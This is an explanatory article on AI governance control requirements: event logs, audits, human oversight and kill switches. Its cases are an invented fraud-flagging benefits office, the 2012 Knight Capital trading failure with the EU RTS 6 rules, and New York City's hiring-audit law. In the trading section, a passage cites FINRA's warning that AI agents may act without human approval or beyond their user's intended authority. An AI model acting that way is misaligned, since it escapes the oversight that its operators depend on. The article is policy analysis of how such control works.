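# Human control, logging, audit and shutdown requirements in AI governance

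## What control requirements are and why AI governance relies on them

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards and company policies on how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Many of these rules concern results, such as that a hiring tool should not discriminate or that a diagnostic system should be accurate. Others, called control requirements, oblige an organisation to keep records of what its system did, let someone check those records, give a person the means to step in while the system runs, and have a way to switch it off. These duties apply whatever results the system produces. They can fall on the provider (the organisation that builds or supplies the system), the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or both.

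A control requirement applies to a system whatever results it produces, while an outcome requirement concerns the results themselves. Suppose a city benefits office buys a system that flags claimants for possible fraud. An outcome requirement might be that at least 90 of every 100 flags are correct. A control requirement might be that, for any flag, the office can find out which data produced it, reverse the decision that followed, and stop using the system within an hour. A system could be right 95 times in 100 and still fail the control requirement because nobody at the office can trace any flag to the data behind it. The office could also have excellent control over a system that is right only 60 times in 100, in which case it would know the system was performing badly and could stop using it.

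### The parts of control

Most of the other parts depend on records. The basic form is the event log, in which a system automatically records what it did, when, and under what conditions. Measurement turns records into figures that can be compared with a limit, such as an error rate or the share of decisions that staff overrule. Measurement needs an agreed standard, since two companies that define "error" differently can both report 2 percent and mean different things. An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and produces a written finding.

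Human oversight means that people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. A fallback is the safe state, simpler system or manual process that takes over when the main system fails or someone stops it. A continuity plan sets out how an organisation keeps essential work going when a system it depends on becomes unavailable. A kill switch, the bluntest form of control, shuts a system down quickly, usually by cutting its access, its computing power or its ability to act. Whether governments should be able to order a shutdown is a separate and newer dispute. Fallbacks and shutdown are hard to separate in practice, because an office that cannot pay anyone without its software will not dare to shut it down.

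Auditors and security engineers also sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops a harm before it happens, a detective control reveals that something has gone wrong, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. The same caseworker can be a preventive control when reviewing a flag before the office stops a payment and a corrective control when hearing appeals afterwards, because the label depends on use. An organisation that relies only on preventive controls has no way of learning that they have failed.

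### One risk through the control cycle

In practice these parts form a cycle. The organisation identifies a risk, chooses a control and sets a trigger, which is the stated condition under which the control must or may be used. It then tests the arrangement, records what happens, has someone audit the records, and corrects the problems the audit finds. The cycle then starts again because the corrections have changed the system.

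At the invented benefits office, the risk comes from a shortcut in the software, which compares each month's bank deposits with one-twelfth of the claimant's declared yearly income. A farm worker who earns nearly everything in summer therefore looks like someone hiding wages in July, and could lose the rent money over a lawful pattern of work.

The office chooses a preventive control under which the system cannot stop a payment until a caseworker has opened the file and confirmed the flag. It also sets a trigger: if caseworkers reject more than 30% of the flags on seasonal workers in any week, the office stops using the system and returns to its fallback of checking files at random. Before launch, staff test the trigger with a batch of flags they know to be wrong. The test fails because the case file has no field for seasonal work, so nobody can calculate the rejection rate for that group.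 The office adds the field, and the trigger works when staff repeat the test. From then on, the event log stores the time of each flag, the software version, the deposits compared, the caseworker's decision and how long the file was open.

Six months later an outside auditor draws 200 confirmed flags on seasonal workers and finds that 70 were wrong. The trigger had never fired because caseworkers had rejected only 4 flags in every 100, typically after a 40-second review, according to the log. This is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. Careful review would have rejected about 38 flags in every 100, well over the limit, but the trigger counted caseworkers' rejections, so when the preventive control failed, the detective control failed with it. The office repays the 70 claimants, reopens the files outside the sample, and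 replaces the yearly average with a month-by-month comparison. It also bases the trigger on a weekly re-check by staff who cannot see the system's flags, a change that needs its own test.

### Why rules ask for control

Regulators cannot predict what the most advanced AI models will do, so they cannot test a model once, approve it and leave it alone. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests such models, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend, as Faisal reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human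 control, calls for global action* (2026). A fraud-flagging tool is far simpler than these models and fails in more ordinary ways, mostly because the people it assesses differ from the cases its makers tested.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, accepts that even a perfectly designed safety policy will let some serious harms through. It therefore argues for systems for reporting harms after release, so that regulators can see what happened and act on it.

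Some errors will still get through, and some of those are hard to undo. The office can restore a stopped payment, but by then the claimant may have lost their home, which the office cannot easily restore. A corrective control therefore loses value with every week of delay. When a harm is irreversible, only preventing it or stopping it early helps.

Someone also has to be answerable for what an AI system does. If nobody understood the system or had any power over it, nobody could fairly be blamed for an accident, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap. People also should not be subject to decisions that nobody can change. Even a claimant whose payment was stopped for good reason has an interest in seeing the grounds and contesting them. More reliable AI would weaken the arguments from unpredictability and reversibility, but it would have little effect on the arguments about answerability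 and challenge, because these concern what an institution owes the people it makes decisions about.

### Control in the international principles

These reasons already shaped official texts before the current generation of AI systems. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets out seven requirements for AI systems, four of which contain control duties. The robustness requirement includes a fallback plan, the transparency requirement includes traceability, and the accountability requirement includes auditability and a route to redress. The requirement on human agency and oversight offers three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in each decision; with a human on the loop, a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in; with a human in command, people decide whether and when to use the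 system at all. The requirements on fairness and on social and environmental well-being mostly describe outcomes.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI a few weeks later. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a political commitment with no legal force. It covers human oversight, traceability, and information that lets people challenge an output that harms them. In May 2024 ministers added that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. They also expanded the text on traceability and risk management and moved it under accountability, which makes record-keeping part of accountability.

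UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued its own recommendation in 2021. The copy hosted by the Internet Governance Forum includes a caution that addressing risks should not hamper innovation. The recommendation is firmer on control than the OECD's. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, states should ensure they can always attribute ethical and legal liability for AI systems to humans, and people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to machines. The summary also lists audit, impact assessment and whistleblower protection among the mechanisms states should develop.

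So the principles largely agree. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reaches the same conclusion about the European, OECD and British approaches. It finds that the difficulty lies in applying them day to day, above all in fields such as healthcare and law, where translating regulation into computer science requirements can introduce ambiguity.

The most recent call for agreement came from Britain on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

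- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

Reporting, independent checking, and the ability to notice a fault and step in are control requirements. Having AI that "does what we want" is an outcome, not a control requirement, and the government's own institute had said a day earlier that nobody knows how to guarantee it. The proposal has no technical content yet, but the institute is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

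### Meaningful human control

All of these texts require human control, but none of them explains how to tell real control from a person's mere presence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make an influential philosophical attempt to draw this distinction in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners had endorsed it without a detailed theory of what it meant. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter morally, or may know so little that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on.

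Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A severe phobia stops the process from responding to reasons, and a brainwashed person acts from a process that isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

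The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. At the benefits office, the reason for stopping a payment is that the claimant hid income, so the system must be one that would flag the case if the claimant had hidden income and would not flag it otherwise. It fails the second requirement when it flags seasonal workers who hid nothing. A system that works with probabilities can still pass if someone sets a reasonable threshold for reliability.

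The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the case of programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the moral decisions belong to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody in this case satisfies the condition, even though they all mean no harm. The benefits office could easily have the same problem if the software company's engineers knew about the yearly average and trusted caseworkers to catch its mistakes, while the caseworkers assumed that the software had already done the checking.

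On this account, a person can control an action without being close to it. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think good design and planning could be enough in principle, but they doubt that existing military targeting procedures would suffice, because a commander can follow every step without understanding the weapon. They also say that control does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is culpable because of that control.

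The account is hard to apply. A regulator can check whether a trained and informed person is responsible for a system, but to check for tracking, the regulator must first decide whose reasons the system should respond to and how responsive it must be. By design, the theory leaves both to the context.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of control requirements say that they reward paperwork, because an organisation can appoint an overseer, keep a log and commission an audit without improving its system. The Next Web (2022), a technology news site, rated the European guidelines' requirement on human oversight "poor", calling its three arrangements "wildly subjective" and heavily dependent on marketing and corporate jargon. This is a trade journalist's opinion rather than research, but the concern is reasonable. The expert group followed up in July 2020 with a self-assessment checklist.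 The OECD advises governments to adopt "outcome-based approaches", which leave organisations free to choose their methods.

Even a regulator who cares only about results needs procedural requirements, because they produce the evidence for judging those results. Bommasani and colleagues describe systemic opacity in key areas of the AI industry and the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach, with policies that generate evidence through published information, outside evaluation and reports of harm. The benefits office would have looked fine on its own figures, with 96 of every 100 flags confirmed, and the auditor could find the problem only because the files had been stored.

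I find this reply mostly right, but it covers only procedures that could bring bad news.

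## Automated trading: the Knight Capital failure and mandatory kill switches

On 1 August 2012, an order router at the American stockbroker Knight Capital began trading out of control. The router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to stock exchanges, built up unintended holdings in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million on them. The router was conventional code, not AI in today's sense, but it acted faster than its operators could work out what it was doing. Knight had already done much of the paperwork its regulator required, including a list of its controls, written procedures for reviewing them and a yearly certificate signed by its chief executive. European law now requires trading firms to have a kill switch for this kind of emergency.

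### How the failure unfolded

The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router received "parent" orders from customers and broke them into smaller "child" orders. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

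In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete. Staff installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new function on seven servers and the defective Power Peg on the eighth.

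At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them, so nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

Once trading opened, the eighth server sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not send this information to the router. Senior staff could see a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm could not match to an order. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. Because the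 account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the growing position was coming from.

Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so further orders triggered Power Peg on those servers as well.

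By the time Knight stopped sending orders, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. The firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

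Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had grown at a steady rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The real rate was almost certainly uneven. The failed fix spread the fault to more servers at a time the SEC does not give, and a large holding is harder to sell at a good price than a small one. Both suggest that losses in the first five minutes were below the average, though heavy trading at the opening may have made them higher.

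### The American rule Knight broke

An SEC rule against this kind of accident was already in force. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), known as the market access rule or Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, and its main parts applied from July 2011. It requires automatic controls that block orders exceeding the firm's preset capital or credit limits. Firms must also block erroneous orders, including duplicates, document their controls and review them at least yearly. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

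Knight had controls at several earlier points in its system but too few at the router, the last point before the market. The SEC found no control there that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would have directly addressed the endless repetition. Knight's other safeguards had similar gaps. One blocked orders priced too far from the market price, but it did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

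The reviews that should have found these gaps mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The chief executive's certificate stated that Knight had "processes" for complying, but not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as an unintentional drafting error, but also as a breach of the rule.

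Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, capital limits and incident response. The fine was small next to the trading loss, which had already given Knight a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident. The case partly supports critics of paper compliance, since a year of reviews had missed the fault. But the rule also required automatic limits on the orders that reached the market. This requirement addressed the right danger, and Knight did not comply with it.

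### The European standard

The EU's rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets technical standards for firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. Most of the main duties in RTS 6 correspond to something that went wrong at Knight.

| What went wrong at Knight | What RTS 6 requires |
| --- | --- |
| A technician missed one server and nobody checked | A designated person reviews each material change beforehand; the firm records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it |
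| Nobody retested the old code after a related change | Testing, away from live trading, that the system does not behave in unintended ways |
| The router repeated orders without limit | A count of repeated executions that disables the system at a set number until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Exposure grew with nothing to stop it | Automatic blocking of orders that would endanger the firm's own risk limits |
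| The monitoring screen gave no alerts and fell behind | Monitoring by both the trader and independent risk staff, with alerts within five seconds; yearly tests at twice the highest volume of the past six months |
| Staff could not trace the positions to their source | The ability to link every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client; regular comparison of the firm's logs with outside records |
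| No procedure said when to disconnect the router | Kill functionality, a policy for using it, and continuity arrangements that the firm tests every year |
| Reviews overlooked a possible router failure | A yearly self-assessment, which internal auditors check where the firm has them and senior management approves |

The kill functionality is the ability to immediately cancel "any or all" of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues, which is narrower than its name suggests. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) called it essential where an algorithm misbehaves but, in answer to a question, said the duty does not in practice oblige firms to have a single button for everything. At Knight, cancelling the waiting orders would have achieved little on its own because the router would have sent more. Someone also had to shut down the router, and RTS 6 covers that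 kind of shutdown separately under continuity arrangements.

Limits on the size of single orders would probably have failed as well. Knight traded 397 million shares in 4 million trades, or about 100 shares a trade, which is an ordinary size. The count of repeated executions fits the fault much better. RTS 6 does less about the missed server and the unread emails. A manager can review a change properly and still not notice that a technician has copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The five-second alerts concern unexpected trading, whereas Knight's emails reported a software error before the market opened. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation, or a procedure for handling the emails, could have averted the event.

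### Automatic limits as triggers

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that filled up with unwanted shares, but the limit was not connected to anything. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. At a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in under a second, too fast for any person to react. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they breached profit and loss limits.

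A position limit that stops trading by itself is a trigger with automatic measurement and response. The trigger at the invented benefits office failed because it counted rejections by caseworkers who were barely reading the files. A position limit counts the trades themselves, so it works even when staff are tired or distracted. Someone still has to choose a sensible number. A limit set too high does nothing until the damage is large, and one set too low interrupts normal business until traders look for ways around it.

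ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader that an order is approaching a limit, and the trader may override it. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot lift it alone or avoid it by splitting the order. Changing a hard block's settings requires a review involving risk and compliance staff. Firms should also count how often each control is triggered and use the counts when revising the limits.

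The non-binding briefing also covers the exact fault that occurred at Knight. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order so that the algorithm doesn't loop. ESMA issued this guidance more than thirteen years after the accident.

### Why stopping is not the end of the problem

When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held the $3.5 billion of shares and had to buy back the $3.15 billion it had sold short. Cancelling an order does not reverse a trade that has already gone through. Until Knight closed these positions, its loss changed with share prices, and closing them quickly risked moving those prices against it.

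Stopping an algorithm can even create a new exposure. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of one bank's shares and means to sell $10 million of a similar bank's shares at the same moment, so that a general fall in bank shares costs it little. If the kill switch shuts off the algorithm after the purchase but before the sale, the firm is left with $10 million of unprotected shares, and a 3 percent fall costs it $300,000.

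RTS 6 requires firms to plan for shutdown. They need alternative arrangements for managing their outstanding orders and positions, and they must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. In practice, the fallback is to close the positions by hand, so people with the authority and information to do this must be available when the kill switch is used.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

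The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, examined ten firms of different sizes in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server so that an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Most of the weaknesses were organisational. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, some firms had not settled who was responsible for which control, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well enough to challenge anyone. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a public information request, that it had required two firms to attest formally to their progress.

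These results are encouraging about the part of the system whose failure cost Knight the most. But they come from ten firms, and the FCA relied largely on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, along with data requests and meetings. ESMA was less satisfied after a joint exercise with national regulators in 2024, which followed a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. It found that most firms had built in pre-trade controls, but that their practices often diverged and were "not always robust".

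AI makes the testing duties harder to apply, because RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial change, and a machine-learning system can change through retraining without a programmer rewriting any code. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms should take account of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits, and must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. If an outside company supplies the algorithm, the trading firm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. Trading by AI does not currently count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so for now most of the requirements that apply to it come from RTS 6.

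American guidance on newer AI tools is looser. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the industry body that oversees American brokers, warns that AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) may act without human approval or beyond their user's intended authority. It says firms "may wish to consider" storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version was in use, deciding where a person should check the work, and restricting what agents can do. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that in January 2026 FINRA was still inviting firms to describe how they were approaching agents.

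### How far the comparison with general-purpose AI holds

Trading suits a kill switch unusually well because orders can pass through one gateway, each has a quantity, and the firm can add up its exposure in money. Knight could have detected its fault with simple arithmetic, because child orders for a 1,000-share purchase should never total more than 1,000 shares.

A general-purpose AI service has no equivalent sum. The same model may draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question within a second, and no single figure tracks the harm across these tasks. Usage may jump only because a popular product has launched, and one harmful answer would not show up in the totals. An agent told to clean up a customer database is similarly hard to check, because the instruction doesn't specify how many records it should delete. FINRA adds that long chains of reasoning can make an agent's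 results hard to trace, which is a problem for any control that depends on finding the source of an action quickly.

Some of the trading controls carry over to AI agents that act through a narrow channel. A company could cap the payments an agent makes in an hour, or disable it after a set number of repeated actions until a named employee switches it back on. These limits would catch a runaway loop like Knight's, but not a single damaging action that stayed within them. Someone would also have to set them separately for each use.

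Stopping a whole AI service is cruder than cancelling a firm's orders, since it also cuts off people whose use was harmless. Proposed AI shutdown laws therefore need triggers other than a sum of money, and organisations that rely on a model need continuity plans. Incentives also differ, because Knight bore most of the measurable loss itself, so a limit that protected the firm also gave the market some protection. An AI provider can cause serious harm to other people while its own finances look healthy.

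## New York City's hiring law: a required audit and its measure of bias

Hiring software that treats a group of applicants unfairly harms those applicants, but the employer may never notice, because it does not find out how the people it rejected would have done the job. New York City's Local Law 144 therefore requires employers that use hiring software to have an outside auditor measure, every year, how it treats each sex and racial group, and to publish the results. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and it has applied since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

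The law requires a defined measure of bias and an auditor with no stake in the result, both of which critics of box-ticking usually ask for. But it leaves each employer to judge whether its own software falls under the law, and researchers who looked for the published audits found very few.

### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a person. The law applies only when an employer or employment agency uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. It does not cover spreadsheets, but it can cover a CV scanner that picks candidates for interview, even though a person makes the final choice.

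The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, then defined the quoted phrase in its rules. Under that definition, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The law applies if an employer gives a software score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 30 percent and a writing test 30 percent. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, although the same software still scores the same people and its score may still decide many close cases. The law does not require the employer to tell the city which weights it uses.

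### What a covered employer must do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor.

Auditors normally work from historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants, and they may pool records from several employers. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, they may use test data instead. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' records.

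The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the figures for each group. At least ten business days before it uses the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city of the planned use and of the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes candidates as having a right to "opt out".

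A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so 30 days with an unaudited tool could cost up to $44,000. Failing to give a required notice is a further violation.

### The selection rate and the impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

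Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job. The second row for women shows the result if the tool selects one fewer woman.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 36 | 24% | 0.80 |
| Women, one fewer selected | 150 | 35 | 23.3% | 0.78 |

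The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

That one woman matters because of the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. It is not the legal test of discrimination, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

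Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, whether 0.8 or any other value. DCWP's rules include a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it, notify candidates and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and the published figure might help a rejected applicant who sues.

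The federal government is dropping both of the federal standards involved. The race and sex categories in Local Law 144 come from the EEO-1, a form on which large companies report the make-up of their workforce. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and on 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to do so, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind its guidelines containing the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that final action was targeted for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. Losing the four-fifths rule would not change the city's calculation, which never depended on it. But the city may now have to write its own list of race and sex categories, because it defined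 them by reference to the federal form.

### What the ratio leaves out

In a small group, one person's score can change the ratio a lot. DCWP's "culture fit" example includes eight Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants, five of whom score above the median, for a ratio of 0.97. If only four did, the ratio would be 0.78. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but these eight people are almost 5 percent of the sample, so the auditor must publish their ratio even though it means very little.

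Missing data can matter even more. Suppose another 50 applicants in the worked example had not stated their sex. The auditor would leave them out and still report a ratio of 0.80. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's true rate would be 36 of 200, or 18 percent, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them instead, the women's rate would be 43 percent, well above the men's.

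Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), ran this calculation on employers' published audits. Eighty-three percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they included. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though the researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. That is still a lot of uncertainty for ratios that employers report to two or three decimal places.

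The choice of metric also affects which disparities an audit detects. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25. A different problem arises when a tool rejects few people. If 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass, the impact ratio is 0.92, even though the tool rejects women at five times the rate of men.

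Even the basic formula has caused confusion. The denominator is the rate for the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 percent of audits. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

None of these figures measures how well the tool finds suitable workers. Software that picked names at random would get a ratio close to 1.00 in a large enough sample. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English.

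The required audit also leaves out disability and age. In another case that Consumer Reports describes, the EEOC alleged that a tutoring company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. Local Law 144 would not have required an auditor to compare older and younger applicants.

### How many employers published an audit

Few audits appeared in the law's first months. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from five companies through tips from lawyers and auditors and through the *Cybersecurity Law Report*'s own searches.

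In the first large count, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check whether 391 employers had posted an audit and a notice, and describe what a job applicant would experience on each site. Only 18 employers (4.6 percent) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3 percent) had posted a notice. Employers put these documents in different parts of their websites, so applicants would have had trouble finding them.

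The study cannot show that the 373 employers with no audit were breaking the law. An employer with no audit might not use such software, or might give it too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have stopped using the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were pulling back. Or it might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the facts that would settle it are inside the company. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

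Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year, up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. More than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report they cite, but not all such software falls under the law. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

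In the 13 distinct published reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The two findings are compatible because the 13 reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so one low ratio per report would be enough to produce both. Neither study supports strong conclusions about hiring software in general, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them.

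Some audits were nearly worthless. About 16 percent of the reports relied on test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats people.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that judged DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper reports that DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has established that all 17 were breaches, but even if only half were, DCWP would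 have missed most of them.

DCWP took the 32 companies from Cornell University and ACLU publications that listed employers with published audits. These employers had already accepted that the law applied to them, so DCWP could not have found one that had wrongly decided it did not.

DCWP otherwise relied mainly on complaints, and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, and 75 percent of their calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. A bigger difficulty is that applicants usually learn about the software from the employer's notice, and the law does not require one from an employer that thinks it is not covered.

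In its response, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking and more technical help from the city's technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals leave the main weakness in enforcement unfixed. DCWP rarely looks for violations, so the fact that it finds few is weak evidence that few exist.

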